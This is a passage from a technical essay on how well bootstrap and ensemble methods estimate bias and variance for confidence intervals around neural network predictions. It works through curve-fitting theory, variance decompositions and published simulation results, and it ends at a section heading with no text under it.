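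If the bias comes from limited data, retraining on the same inputs reveals none of it. A wide network trained without a penalty fits the training outcomes exactly and fills the gaps between inputs by a fixed rule. When it is retrained on the first network's predictions at those inputs, it fills the gaps in the same way and reproduces the first network, so the estimated bias is zero.

The pairs bootstrap instead resamples the real outcomes, which still contain the lost detail. But each retrained network loses that detail again, and the bootstrap compares it with a first network that lost it too. The two differ only in that the retrained network has about 63% of the distinct examples. Simon and colleagues found that when a strong penalty or short training is what limits a network, the number of examples hardly affects its error. In that case, the pairs bootstrap estimates a bias of about zero.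 In the 100-example illustration without a penalty, a retrained network recovers 62% of component 32 and 9% of component 127, so the bootstrap estimates biases of −0.18 and −0.11, while the true biases are −0.20 and −0.80.

### Why tuning for accuracy keeps the bias

Statisticians encountered this problem in curve fitting long before deep networks. Hall (1992), in *Effect of Bias Estimation on Coverage Accuracy of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, called the bootstrap a poor estimator of the bias in fitted curves. He studied probability densities, but the same difficulty arises in regression.

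Consider a simple smoother that estimates $f(x)$ from the outcomes in a window of width $h$ around $x$. A wider window averages over more examples, which lowers the variance, but it also rounds off peaks and fills in troughs. For a smooth function of one input, the bias is proportional to $h^2$ and the variance to $1/(nh)$, so

$$\text{mean squared error} = A h^4 + \frac{B}{nh},$$

where $A$ depends on the curvature of $f$ and $B$ on the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives

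$$A h^4 = \frac14 \cdot \frac{B}{nh}.$$

At the most accurate window, the squared bias is a quarter of the variance, so the bias is half the standard deviation at every $n$. With 32 times as much data, the best window is half as wide, and the bias and the standard deviation both fall by a factor of four. The prediction improves, but the interval narrows at the same rate as the bias, so coverage stays the same.

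Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, derive the same ratio for the least favorable function of a given smoothness. A nominal 95% interval that ignores the bias then covers the truth 92.1% of the time. If the window is 50% wider than the best one, the bias grows to 1.4 standard deviations and coverage falls to 71.9%. They also simulated datasets of 500 points from six test functions. Standard automatic methods for choosing the window tended to choose one that was much too wide, so intervals that relied on them had very poor coverage on at least one function.

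The three-point loss of coverage at the best window understates the problem at some inputs. *A simple bootstrap method for constructing nonparametric confidence bands for functions* (Hall and Horowitz, 2013) shows that with unlimited data the coverage at each $x$ still follows the earlier coverage formula with the correct width, because the ratio of bias to standard deviation settles at a fixed value that depends on $x$. Coverage reaches the nominal level only where that value is zero, and it is worst near peaks and troughs. Suppose $f$ is straight over three quarters of the inputs and curved over the rest, and one window is used for all of them. The most accurate window still makes the average squared bias a quarter of the variance, but all of the bias is in the curved part, where it equals a full standard deviation. Coverage is 83% in the curved part and 95% elsewhere, which averages to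 92%.

Squared bias grows relative to variance as the number of inputs increases. With $d$ inputs, the variance of the window estimate is proportional to $1/(nh^d)$, and the same calculation gives a squared bias of $d/4$ times the variance. With eight inputs, the bias is 1.4 standard deviations and coverage is 71%. With sixteen, coverage is 48%. A network can do better than a local average if the function has a simpler structure that the network can learn, so these figures show the direction of the effect but don't predict a network's coverage.

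Practitioners tune networks by picking the weight penalty or stopping time that gives the lowest error on held-out data, which minimizes the sum of squared bias and variance. This doesn't ensure that the bias is small relative to the standard deviation. Retuning on every resample doesn't help either. Hall and Horowitz warn against it in curve fitting because the bootstrap estimates the bias poorly, so retuning balances the variance against an inaccurate estimate of the bias.

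Even where the bootstrap estimate of the bias is right on average, it is too noisy to be of much use. The first fitted curve contains random wiggles from the noise in its data. Smoothing it again flattens those wiggles along with the real peaks, and the bootstrap counts all the flattening as bias. Hall and Horowitz show that the ratio of the estimated bias to the true bias does not converge to 1 as the dataset grows. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) likewise puts the noise in the estimate at about the size of the bias. For a penalized smoother with eigenvalues falling as $1/k^2$, the noise in the bias estimate is 35% of the prediction's standard deviation, which is 70% of the true bias if that bias is half a standard deviation. Hall advised smoothing less to keep the bias small, although *On the Effect of Bias Estimation on Coverage Accuracy in Nonparametric Inference* (2015) later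 defended explicit correction with a suitably adjusted standard error.

### Bias that passes for noise

Many networks output a noise variance as well as a mean, and people then read the noise variance as irreducible uncertainty and the ensemble's spread as uncertainty about the model. Jiménez and colleagues tested this division on a problem with one input and a known truth,

$$f(x) = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right),$$

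with noise of standard deviation $x^2$. The function goes through more than seven full waves between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.4$, where there is almost no noise. Beyond that it declines smoothly while the noise grows. They trained ensembles of networks with four hidden layers on 50, 100 or 500 examples.

On the left side, the deep ensembles failed to recover the waves. Their spread there was nevertheless small, so they indicated little uncertainty about the model, and their noise estimates were far above the true noise. The training method explains the second result. The network learns the noise variance from the squared gaps between the outcomes and its own predicted mean, and these gaps include the network's error:

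$$\text{average estimated noise variance} = \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2(x) + \bigl(f(x) - \hat f(x)\bigr)^2.$$

At $x = 0.1$ the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the prediction is off by 0.5, the network learns a noise standard deviation of about 0.5, which is fifty times too large.

Jiménez and colleagues also measured the bias by retraining on fresh datasets. The table shows their averages over the test inputs. The last two columns are calculated from the others, with the spread expressed as a standard deviation.

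| Examples | Ensemble | Average bias | Variance of the predictions | Spread | Bias ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Bootstrapped | 0.125 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| 100 | Deep | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 1.8 |
| 500 | Bootstrapped | 0.085 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 500 | Deep | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 1.6 |

Five times as much data reduced the bias by about a third, but the spread also shrank, so the ratio of bias to spread barely changed. The curve-fitting theory predicts this pattern for well-tuned smoothers. Resampling the data didn't help, since the ratio was as large for bootstrapped ensembles as for deep ensembles.

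Jiménez and colleagues blame the bias on regularization, meaning penalties, early stopping and similar constraints. Other causes probably contributed. Only about 18% of the examples fall below $x = 0.4$, so a dataset of 100 has roughly 18 points there from which to learn more than seven waves. Their training recipe for these ensembles uses a fixed number of passes through the data and mentions no weight penalty, so the networks may also have missed fine detail because they learn it slowly.

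They tried several other ways of measuring uncertainty, including Bayesian ones, and every method that indicated little model uncertainty overestimated the noise on the left side. A second experiment used 1.2 million New York taxi trips. The true noise was unknown, so they approximated it with networks trained on all the trips and compared it with estimates from networks trained on 1% of them. The two differed most where the networks trained on less data were most biased. This comparison is weaker than the synthetic one because the networks trained on all the trips may also be biased.

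Prediction intervals that include the estimated noise, like Contarino's, widen with this error, while confidence intervals stay narrow and miss $f(x)$. Mislabeling the error as noise also misleads anyone deciding where to collect more data. More examples seem unhelpful where estimated noise is high and model uncertainty is low, but the left side of this problem fits that description and needs them most.

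### Does averaging over resamples remove it?

Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2021) argue in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks* that intervals centered on the average of $T$ networks, each trained on its own resample, need no bias correction unless $T$ is small. They reason that if a single network has bias $\mu$, the average of $T$ networks has bias $\mu/T$.

This is an error. If each network's prediction is $f(x) + \mu$ on average, then the expected value of their average is

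$$\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(f(x) + \mu\bigr) = f(x) + \mu.$$

Averaging a hundred networks that each have a bias of −0.2 gives a bias of −0.2, not −0.002. Dividing by the number of networks, $T$, is correct for the variance of independent errors, which partly cancel because some are positive and some negative. Biases would cancel only if some networks were systematically too high at $x$ and others too low. Networks trained on resamples share the same design, penalty and training time, so they err in the same direction at the same peaks.

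Calvo-Pardo and colleagues also divide the variance across the resampled networks by the number of networks, $T$, which assumes that the networks' errors are uncorrelated. But all the resamples come from one dataset, so averaging more networks doesn't remove the error due to that dataset's peculiarities. If most of the variance comes from the data, a 95% confidence interval from this formula with 100 networks would be about a tenth of the correct width and would cover $f(x)$ only about 16% of the time, even without bias.

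Neither mistake would be obvious in the simulations by Calvo-Pardo and colleagues, which tested prediction intervals. Their formula for the averaged prediction, like Contarino's, uses a noise estimate that already contains the squared bias. The bootstrap intervals they tested had coverage close to the nominal level at 95% and 99%. For intervals around a single network's prediction, they propose subtracting the bootstrap estimate of the bias, which moves the center to the average position of the basic interval. This is better than relying on the average, but it corrects only the part of the bias that the retrained networks reproduce.

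Huang and colleagues correctly treat averaging over seeds as a way to reduce only the variance between training runs. Their coverage guarantee is for $h^*(x)$, the prediction that this average would approach with unlimited data, under whatever weight penalty remains in that limit. If some penalty remains, $h^*$ is a smoothed version of the true function $f$, and an interval can contain $h^*(x)$ 95% of the time while rarely containing $f(x)$. Huang and colleagues consider the difference between $h^*$ and $f$ usually negligible because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. But this shows only that suitable weights exist, and training with a penalty can still lead to different ones.

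## How much of the variation comes from the data, and how much from the training run?

Even for an unbiased prediction, a confidence interval has the right coverage only if its width matches the prediction's variance. Each way of retraining networks measures a different mixture of data variance and training-run variance, and the right mixture depends on how many networks are averaged to make the final prediction.

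### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance makes the split exact. As before, $D$ is the training set, $\gamma$ the seed, and $\bar f_D(x)$ the average prediction over all seeds for one dataset. Then

$$\text{Var}\bigl(\hat f_{D,\gamma}(x)\bigr) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\bigl(\bar f_D(x)\bigr)}_{V_{\text{data}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\text{Var}_\gamma\bigl(\hat f_{D,\gamma}(x)\mid D\bigr)\bigr]}_{V_{\text{run}}}.$$

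*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) uses the same split. Measuring $V_{\text{data}}$ exactly would take infinitely many networks for each dataset, so that their average no longer depends on the seeds. The split averages the training-run variance over datasets because that variance can differ between datasets.

Now suppose the final prediction is the average of $M$ networks trained on the same data with different seeds. For a given dataset, the networks scatter independently around $\bar f_D(x)$, so averaging them divides that scatter by $M$. But all $M$ networks share the same dataset, so averaging does nothing to the variation of $\bar f_D(x)$ itself. The variance of the average is therefore

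$$V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{M}.$$

Averaging five networks removes 80% of the training-run variance, but the data variance stays the same however many are averaged. Sluijterman and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the data error and the training error are independent. Huang and colleagues point out that the two are dependent, and prove the formula assuming only that the seeds are independent once the data are fixed.

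### What each way of retraining captures

| How the networks differ | What their spread measures |
|---|---|
| New seeds, same data (deep ensemble) | Training-run variance |
| New resamples, new seeds (bootstrapped ensemble) | The bootstrap's approximation of the data variance, plus the training-run variance |
| New resamples, one fixed seed | The same approximation, plus an unknown part of the training-run variance |
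| Restarts from a saved checkpoint on new outcomes | Roughly the data variance, with some training-run variance mixed in |

The first two rows are uncontroversial. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) describes them in the same way for networks that generate data.

The third row is less obvious, since fixing the seed seems to switch off the training-run variance. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) shows what goes wrong by splitting the variance into three parts:

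$$V_{\text{total}} = V_D + V_S + V_{DS}.$$

The data variance, $V_D$, is the variance due to the dataset after averaging over seeds. $V_S$ is the variance due to the seed after averaging over datasets, and $V_{DS}$ is the variance that comes only from particular combinations of dataset and seed. The training-run variance is $V_S + V_{DS}$. Among networks trained on different datasets with the same seed, the variance is $V_D + V_{DS}$, so fixing the seed removes only $V_S$.

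In the wide-network theory described earlier, $V_{DS}$ can be zero. In Huang and colleagues' formula, the trained network is the sum of a term that depends on the recorded outcomes and a term that depends on the starting weights. If only the outcomes change and the inputs stay the same, the two terms don't interact, so fixing the seed isolates the data variance exactly. Resampling whole examples also changes the inputs, so the two terms are no longer separate.

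Ordinary networks behave very differently from this theory. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent and kept everything else identical. After three passes through the data, the accuracy of the original and altered networks differed by more than 10 percentage points. At the end of training, networks that differed only in this way disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% for networks that differed in every source of randomness.

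If such a small change acts like a new seed, replacing a third of the training examples surely does too. The seed then has almost no consistent effect across datasets, so $V_S$ is close to zero and nearly all the training-run variance is in $V_{DS}$. A bootstrap with a fixed seed would give about the same spread as one with new seeds.

This depends on the network and on how long it trains. Summers and Dinneen found no such instability in linear models, but it appeared when they added one hidden layer. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the one-weight change caused about half as much disagreement as full randomness (0.30% of test images against 0.56%). *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that one source of randomness gives as much variance in accuracy as three after full training, but that varying only the starting weights gives 26% less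 after four passes through the data. Language models show a similar pattern. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the test error of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Each figure comes from five runs, too few to tell them apart. These studies measured networks' scores or chosen classes, so they are indirect evidence about the variance of a numerical prediction.

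Restarting from a checkpoint is a stronger way to hold the training run fixed. Sluijterman and colleagues save each network after 70% of its training, simulate new outcomes from the finished network, and repeat the last 30% of training on those outcomes. They expect the network to have settled into one region of weights by the checkpoint, so that retraining changes it only in response to the new outcomes. The squared difference between the original and retrained predictions estimates the variance due to the data.

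Summers and Dinneen's results suggest that this only partly works. When they kept networks identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and introduced randomness afterwards, the networks' accuracies varied almost as much as with randomness from the start. The variation faded only gradually as they delayed the randomness further. A restart therefore adds some training-run variance, and a late one may leave the network too little time to respond fully to the new outcomes. The share of training repeated also affects the interval's width. In Sluijterman and colleagues' Boston simulation, the average 80% interval was 2.84 wide with 10% of training repeated and 3.70 wide with 40%.

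### A worked example: the strength of concrete

Sluijterman and colleagues checked their restarts on four of the simulated benchmarks described earlier. For each, they trained 50 networks on one simulated dataset and used the variance across them as the training-run variance. They then restarted all 50 to estimate the data variance. They also trained 50 more networks, each on its own freshly simulated outcomes, to measure the total variance, which the two estimates should add up to. In the table, the "by subtraction" column is the measured total minus the training-run variance.

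| Dataset | Measured total | Training-run variance | Data variance, by restart | Data variance, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.44 | 1.52 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Concrete | 13.03 | 6.45 | 6.02 | 6.58 |
| Energy | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Kin8nm | 0.0027 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 | 0.0010 |

On the first three datasets, the sum of the two estimates is within 5% of the measured total. On Kin8nm the sum is 22% too high, although Sluijterman and colleagues describe the agreement as within roughly 10%. The restarts there also overstate the data variance by about 60%. Some of these errors may be due to chance, since a variance computed from 50 networks has a standard error of about 20% at any single input. The data variance here covers less than the one defined above, because the inputs stay fixed and only the outcomes change.

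The Concrete estimates show what these differences do to an interval. Suppose the final prediction is the average of $M = 5$ networks trained on the same data. Its variance is

$$6.02 + \frac{6.45}{5} = 7.31.$$

If an analyst treats the five networks as independent measurements and divides their spread by five, as in the standard error of a mean, the result is 1.29 and the interval is only 42% as wide as it should be. Even with no bias and normal errors, a nominal 95% interval then covers the truth about 59% of the time.

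Another analyst might build the interval around the same average from the full variance of a bootstrapped ensemble, $6.02 + 6.45 = 12.47$. That is the variance of a single network, which is larger than the variance of an average of five, so the interval is 31% too wide and covers the truth about 99% of the time.

Training more networks doesn't fix either interval:

| Networks averaged | Correct variance | Coverage, same-data spread divided by $M$ | Coverage, same-data spread undivided | Coverage, bootstrap spread undivided |
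|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.31 | 59% | 93% | 99% |
| 20 | 6.34 | 34% | 95% | 99% |
| 50 | 6.15 | 22% | 96% | 99% |

Coverage in the first column gets worse because the interval's width keeps shrinking toward zero while the data variance stays at 6.02. The formula of Calvo-Pardo and colleagues, discussed above, has the same error, except that their networks train on different resamples.

Apart from small-sample adjustments, the undivided same-data spread is the error bar that Sluijterman and colleagues use for ordinary deep ensembles. Its coverage looks excellent here only because two errors cancel. The interval leaves out the data variance and counts the training-run variance in full, although averaging the networks has removed most of it. On Concrete the two variances happen to be nearly equal. On Kin8nm they are close enough that the same calculation gives 93% to 97% coverage, which may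 be why deep ensembles did so well there in the coverage tests. If the data variance were three times the training-run variance, the interval around five networks would cover 73%. If it were a tenth of the training-run variance, the interval would be nearly twice as wide as it should be.

A fixed-seed bootstrap on Concrete would give a spread between 6.02 and 12.47, depending on how much of the training-run variance lies in the interaction between data and seed. You couldn't tell from the spread alone where it falls in that range.

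### Which part is larger?

Since the correct width depends on the ratio of the two variances, it would help to know the typical ratio. Published measurements disagree widely.

Sluijterman and colleagues measured how the variance from the data and the variance from the training run change as the amount of data grows, using simulations based on a large dataset of protein structures. At each size they trained 50 networks on the same outcomes and 50 on separately simulated outcomes, then averaged the variance of each group's predictions over 5,000 test inputs. The first group's variance estimates the training-run variance, and subtracting it from the second group's variance gives the data variance. Data variance was the larger part with fewer than about 5,000 training examples and remained substantial well beyond that. It fell roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, slower than the $1/N$ that textbook theory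 predicts, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

Jain and Bates found the opposite balance in four classification tasks. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and they measured disagreement among networks by mutual information. This is the entropy (a measure of how undecided a prediction is) of the networks' averaged prediction, minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. It is zero when all the networks agree. They showed that with plenty of data it is approximately

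$$\frac12 \sum_k \frac{\text{variance of the predicted probability of class } k}{p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$. It therefore behaves like a variance in which disagreement about unlikely classes counts for more.

They made 25 reweighted versions of each training set, trained 25 networks with different seeds on every version, and split the mutual information into a data part and a seed part. For ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs, they used ten versions and ten seeds per version. The last two columns below give the ratio of the data part to the seed part, measured as the slope of a line fitted across the test examples. One column is for the random positive weights used in the main experiments, and the other is for the ordinary resampling used in a follow-up.

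| Task | Training examples | How the networks train | Random weights | Ordinary resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | From scratch | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | From scratch | 0.30 | not tested |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | Small network on features from a pretrained one | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| AG News (news topics) | 120,000 | Adjusting a pretrained language model | 0.37 | 0.47 |

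The seed part is larger than the data part in every row. But the choice of resampling weights more than doubles the ratio on CIFAR-10. It would have almost no effect on the bootstrap variance of a simple statistic such as a sample mean, because both kinds of weight have a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1. However, ordinary resampling drops about 37% of the examples. Jain and Bates attribute the larger data part to these dropped examples, and the difference shows that networks respond strongly to losing examples as well as to having them reweighted.

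The ratios also slightly overestimate the variation from the data relative to the variation from the seed. Averaging 25 seeds leaves 1/25 of the seed variance in each dataset's average, and the method counts this remainder as variation between datasets. If mutual information behaves like a variance, this adds about 0.10 to the ImageNet ratio and 0.04 to each of the others, so the true ImageNet ratio would be nearer 0.2 than 0.3.

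Jain and Bates conclude that practitioners who want to reduce uncertainty may gain more from a bigger ensemble than from more data. This advice is reasonable for someone who uses a single network, but it becomes weaker as the ensemble grows, because averaging ten networks cuts the variance from the seed to about a tenth. By the same approximation, the variance from the data is then larger than the variance from the seed on ImageNet, ISIC and AG News, and ten more networks would remove little of the remaining variance.

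### Why the measurements disagree

The share of the variation that comes from the data probably depends on how noisy the outcomes are. In the protein simulation, every outcome contains random noise, and a network partly fits it, so training on new outcomes produces a noticeably different function. Labels in photograph collections are mostly correct, so a new sample of images contains less new noise.

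*Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (Yen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on physics problems that fit this explanation. The researchers trained about 46,000 neural operators, which are networks that learn to turn one function into another, such as a force field into the resulting flow. The data contained no noise. The starting weights often accounted for the largest share of the variance in the networks' overall error, although the size of that share depended on the architecture. Variance in overall error is not the same as variance in the prediction at one input. For individual predictions, Yen and colleagues warn that ensembles that vary only the starting weights can understate the uncertainty, because the choice of training functions also matters.

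But noise can't be the whole explanation. By subtraction, the training-run variance was also larger than the data variance on Boston, Energy and Kin8nm, and about equal to it on Concrete, although the outcomes in all four simulations are noisy. Judging by the protein experiment, data variance should have dominated on Boston, Energy and Concrete, which each have about a thousand examples or fewer. In the regression experiments of Jiménez and colleagues, which also had noisy outcomes, the training-run variance was larger than the data variance at almost every test input.

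The amount of data doesn't determine which source of variance is larger either. When Jain and Bates repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with only 5% of the images (2,500), data variance rose from 0.11 to just 0.21 times the seed variance. In the protein simulation, data variance was already larger than seed variance with that few examples.

The experiments also measure variation differently. At a single input, mutual information divides the variance from the data and the variance from the training run by the same probabilities, so their ratio stays about the same. Across inputs, it changes how much each one counts. With two classes, a variance of 0.01 in the predicted probability contributes 0.02 if the true probability is 50% and about 0.11 if it is 95%. Sluijterman and colleagues average plain variance, so a variance of 0.01 counts the same at every input. They also redraw only the outcomes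 to simulate new data, while Jain and Bates reweight whole examples.

How hard the network is to train probably matters as well. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 15 passes and reached 83% accuracy individually, but Jain and Bates got 89% by averaging 25 of them, so individual runs differed a great deal. The ISIC networks start from features learned by another network, which leaves less to chance, and ISIC has the largest data part of the four. None of these experiments varied one factor while holding the others fixed, so this explanation remains a guess. Nobody can look up the ratio for a new problem, so an interval whose width relies on a particular ratio may be badly wrong.

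### Checking against fresh datasets

The bootstrap only approximates the data variance. To test this approximation, Jiménez and colleagues compared ensembles with a reference distribution, the spread of predictions across new datasets and new seeds. For the synthetic problem with the fast waves on its left side, they drew 20 fresh datasets and trained ten networks on each. For the New York taxi trips, where they couldn't draw new data, they split the 1.2 million training trips into 100 subsets of 12,067 and trained five networks on each. Because the subsets don't overlap, they act almost like independent samples from the same population.

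| Problem | Reference variance | Bootstrapped ensemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 100 examples | 0.041 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Synthetic, 500 examples | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Taxi trips | 0.0129 | 0.0082 | 0.0083 |

The bootstrapped ensembles' variance fell well short of the reference variance each time. Assuming no bias and normal errors, the variance ratios in the table mean that a 95% interval around a single network's prediction would cover the truth about 55% of the time with 100 synthetic examples, 65% with 500, and 88% for the taxi trips. Resampling the data should add the data variance to the variance from changing the seed, but it gave no more spread than changing the seed alone. In the taxi experiment, the reference variance is 0.0096 from the training runs plus 0.0033 from the data, and the training-run part alone exceeds the bootstrapped ensemble's total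 variance.

Leaving out the variance from the data therefore can't explain the entire shortfall. In the synthetic problem too, if training-run variance is more than half the total, a deep ensemble's variance should be at least half the reference variance. It was about a sixth with 100 examples and less than a third with 500.

Differences in training may account for some of this. Jiménez and colleagues trained the reference networks for 500 passes at every dataset size. For the ensembles they list 50, 250 and 500 passes, apparently for the datasets of 50, 100 and 500 examples. At 100 examples, the ensemble networks would then have had half as much training as the reference networks. Less training usually reduces variance and increases bias, and the ensemble networks did have a larger average bias (0.125 to 0.147, against 0.084). At 500 examples the training times match but the gap remains.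 Each network in the bootstrapped ensembles also trained on a sample of only 60% of the data, unlike in the usual bootstrap.

At 100 synthetic examples, five of the methods that Jiménez and colleagues tested gave average estimates below the reference of 0.041: the two kinds of ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout (random deletion of units at prediction time), deep evidential regression and a Gaussian process. Three Bayesian methods gave averages above it, with 0.079 for variational inference, 2.1 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 4.2 for the Laplace approximation. Jiménez and colleagues write that all the methods gave estimates below the reference, which these averages contradict. They attribute the high Bayesian estimates to a failure to learn the function, so those estimates are no better as error bars than the low ones.

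## What changes when a network can fit its training data exactly?

A network with many more weights than training examples can usually reproduce every recorded outcome, including the noise, if it trains for long enough without a penalty. Statisticians call this interpolation because the fitted function passes through every data point. An interpolating network can still predict well on new inputs, but it causes two problems for the bootstrap. Its training errors are zero, so the residual and parametric bootstraps can't use them to estimate the noise. The duplicates in a pairs resample also lose most of their effect, so the resample acts like a smaller dataset.

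### Fitted errors that shrink to zero

The residual bootstrap builds its simulated outcomes from the fitted errors $y_i - \hat f(x_i)$. If the network interpolates, these errors are all zero. Each simulated outcome is then

$$y_i^* = \hat f(x_i) + 0 = y_i,$$

so every simulated dataset is identical to the original one. The retrained networks differ only in their seeds. The result is a deep ensemble, and its spread contains none of the data variance that the bootstrap was supposed to add.

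The parametric bootstrap has the same problem. As the network's predictions approach the training outcomes, the noise variance it learns falls towards zero. A classifier that gives every training label a probability close to 1 will simulate labels that nearly always match the recorded ones.

Many networks don't fit their training data exactly, and for these the bootstrap loses only part of the noise. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the network's mean squared error on its training data is 0.25. The simulated noise then has half the correct standard deviation. For a linear smoother, the part of the spread that comes from the data is also halved, so a nominal 95% interval around the average of many networks covers the truth only 67% of the time, even without bias.

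In ordinary linear regression the loss follows an exact formula. If least squares fits $p$ coefficients to $n$ examples whose noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the fitted errors have an average variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(1 - \frac pn\right).$$

When a linear regression has half as many coefficients ($p$) as examples ($n$), its training residuals capture, on average, only half of the noise variance. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sum of squared errors by $n-p$ instead of $n$. Networks have no agreed equivalent of $p$, and at $p = n$, where the regression fits the training data exactly, the correction divides zero by zero.

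Errors on left-out examples don't vanish, but they are larger on average than the noise because they include the error of the fitted function. In least squares with $p$ normally distributed inputs, $n$ training examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a left-out error is about $\sigma^2/(1-p/n)$, which is twice the noise variance at $p = n/2$. The noise estimates in Contarino's prediction intervals were too large for the same reason. Resampling left-out errors therefore replaces an interval that is too narrow with one that is probably too wide.

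### A resample as a smaller dataset

A pairs resample contains about 63.2% of the distinct examples, and its remaining draws are copies. In a sample mean, an outcome drawn three times counts three times, and these unequal counts give the resampled means the right variance. An interpolating network that fits an outcome exactly also fits its copies exactly, so the copies leave no extra error to correct. They can still change how fast the network learns and in what order, but they have little effect on the final fit.

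A simple calculation gives an idea of the consequences. Take an estimator that averages the outcomes but ignores duplicates, and let $m = 0.632\,n$ be the number of distinct examples in a resample. The average of $m$ outcomes picked at random, without repeats, from a dataset of $n$ varies around the full average with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(1 - \frac mn\right) = \sigma^2\left(\frac1m - \frac1n\right).$$

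The full average itself has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the spread captures a share

$$\frac nm - 1 = \frac{1}{0.632} - 1 = 0.58$$

of the true variance. The interval is 24% too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval covers the truth 86.5% of the time.

The delete-$d$ jackknife is a long-standing statistical method for this situation. It leaves out $d$ of the $n$ examples at a time, recomputes the estimate, and multiplies the variance of the results by $(n-d)/d$. If $d$ is 36.8% of $n$, the factor is $0.632/0.368 = 1.72$, and $1.72 \times 0.58 \approx 1$. If each network trains on a random half of the data, the factor is 1 and the variance needs no adjustment.

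These factors are right for an average, and approximately right for any estimator that is nearly linear in the data, meaning that each example shifts the estimate by a small amount that hardly depends on which others are present. Flexible models often don't meet this condition. A model trained on 63% of the data is less stable than one trained on all of it, so its predictions can vary more than these factors imply. This widens the interval, in some settings by much more than ignoring duplicates narrows it.

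Duplicates also cause trouble when the training procedure sets aside part of its data to decide when to stop. If the analyst splits a resample into training and validation parts, copies of the same example land in both. With a 90/10 split, about 59% of the validation cases also occur in the training part. A network that memorizes its training data gets those cases right, so the validation error no longer reveals overfitting. In *Cheap subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals with applications to longitudinal causal inference* (2025), ten-fold cross-validation on a resample gave a random forest an AUC (a score for ranking cases, where 50% is chance) of 64.8%, against 56.9% for a logistic regression of the same form as the model that generated the data. Analysts can avoid the problem by drawing a smaller sample without replacement, or by using the examples left out of the resample to decide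 when to stop, as Heskes did in 1997.

Having fewer distinct points in a resample can also bias scores that involve no retraining. FID, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones, is too high when computed from few images. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) therefore uses resamples of 15,823 observations, which contain about 10,000 distinct ones.

### Two bootstraps that err in opposite directions

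We can measure how strong these effects are in linear regression, where the correct interval is known. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, simulated 500 examples with normally distributed inputs and noise and fitted a linear model by least squares. They then built a 95% percentile interval for one coefficient from 1,000 resamples. They repeated this procedure 1,000 times for each of several values of $p$, the number of coefficients. The fit has no bias and no random seed, so the main possible error is in the interval's width.

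| $p/n$ | Coverage, residual bootstrap | Coverage expected from shrunken errors | Coverage, pairs bootstrap | Width of pairs interval ÷ correct width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.0% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 1.02 |
| 0.3 | 90.2% | 89.9% | 96.7% | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 81.2% | 83.4% | 100.0% | 1.74 |

The third column, calculated from the formula for the variance of the fitted errors, accounts for nearly all of the residual bootstrap's shortfall. When El Karoui and Purdom divided each fitted error by the factor that restores its variance, the intervals had the right coverage.

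The pairs bootstrap instead overestimates the variance. At $p/n = 0.5$, a resample of 500 examples contains about 316 distinct ones to estimate 250 coefficients from. The variance of a least-squares coefficient is roughly proportional to $1/(n-p)$, so a fit to 316 fresh examples would have almost four times the variance of a fit to 500. According to El Karoui and Purdom's theory, the pairs bootstrap variance is too large by a factor of 1.2 at $p/n = 0.3$ and 3 at $p/n = 0.5$. Once $p/n$ exceeds 0.63, a resample has fewer distinct examples than coefficients, and least squares no longer has a unique solution.

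The jackknife fails here too. El Karoui and Purdom proved that the delete-one version overestimates the variance by a factor of $1/(1-p/n)$, which is 2 at $p/n = 0.5$. The missing factor of 1.72 is therefore unreliable for a model that can nearly interpolate its training data.

One proposed repair replaces the number of times $c$ that an example occurs in a resample with the weight $1 - a + ac$, where $a$ is chosen to make the variance correct. At $p/n = 0.5$, the correct value of $a$ is 0.92, and using 0.95 makes the variance about 30% too large. The correct value also depends on how the inputs are distributed. With one heavy-tailed distribution, the ordinary pairs interval was 3.6 times as wide as it should be.

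A modified version of the residual bootstrap was less fragile. It resamples leave-one-out errors after rescaling them to match a separate estimate of the noise variance. El Karoui and Purdom tested it on two regression methods that are less sensitive to outliers than least squares. At $p/n = 0.5$, its intervals covered the truth about 97% of the time, compared with about 82% for the ordinary residual bootstrap. But it needs a good estimate of the noise variance, which least squares can provide only when $p$ is below $n$.

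### Past the point of interpolation

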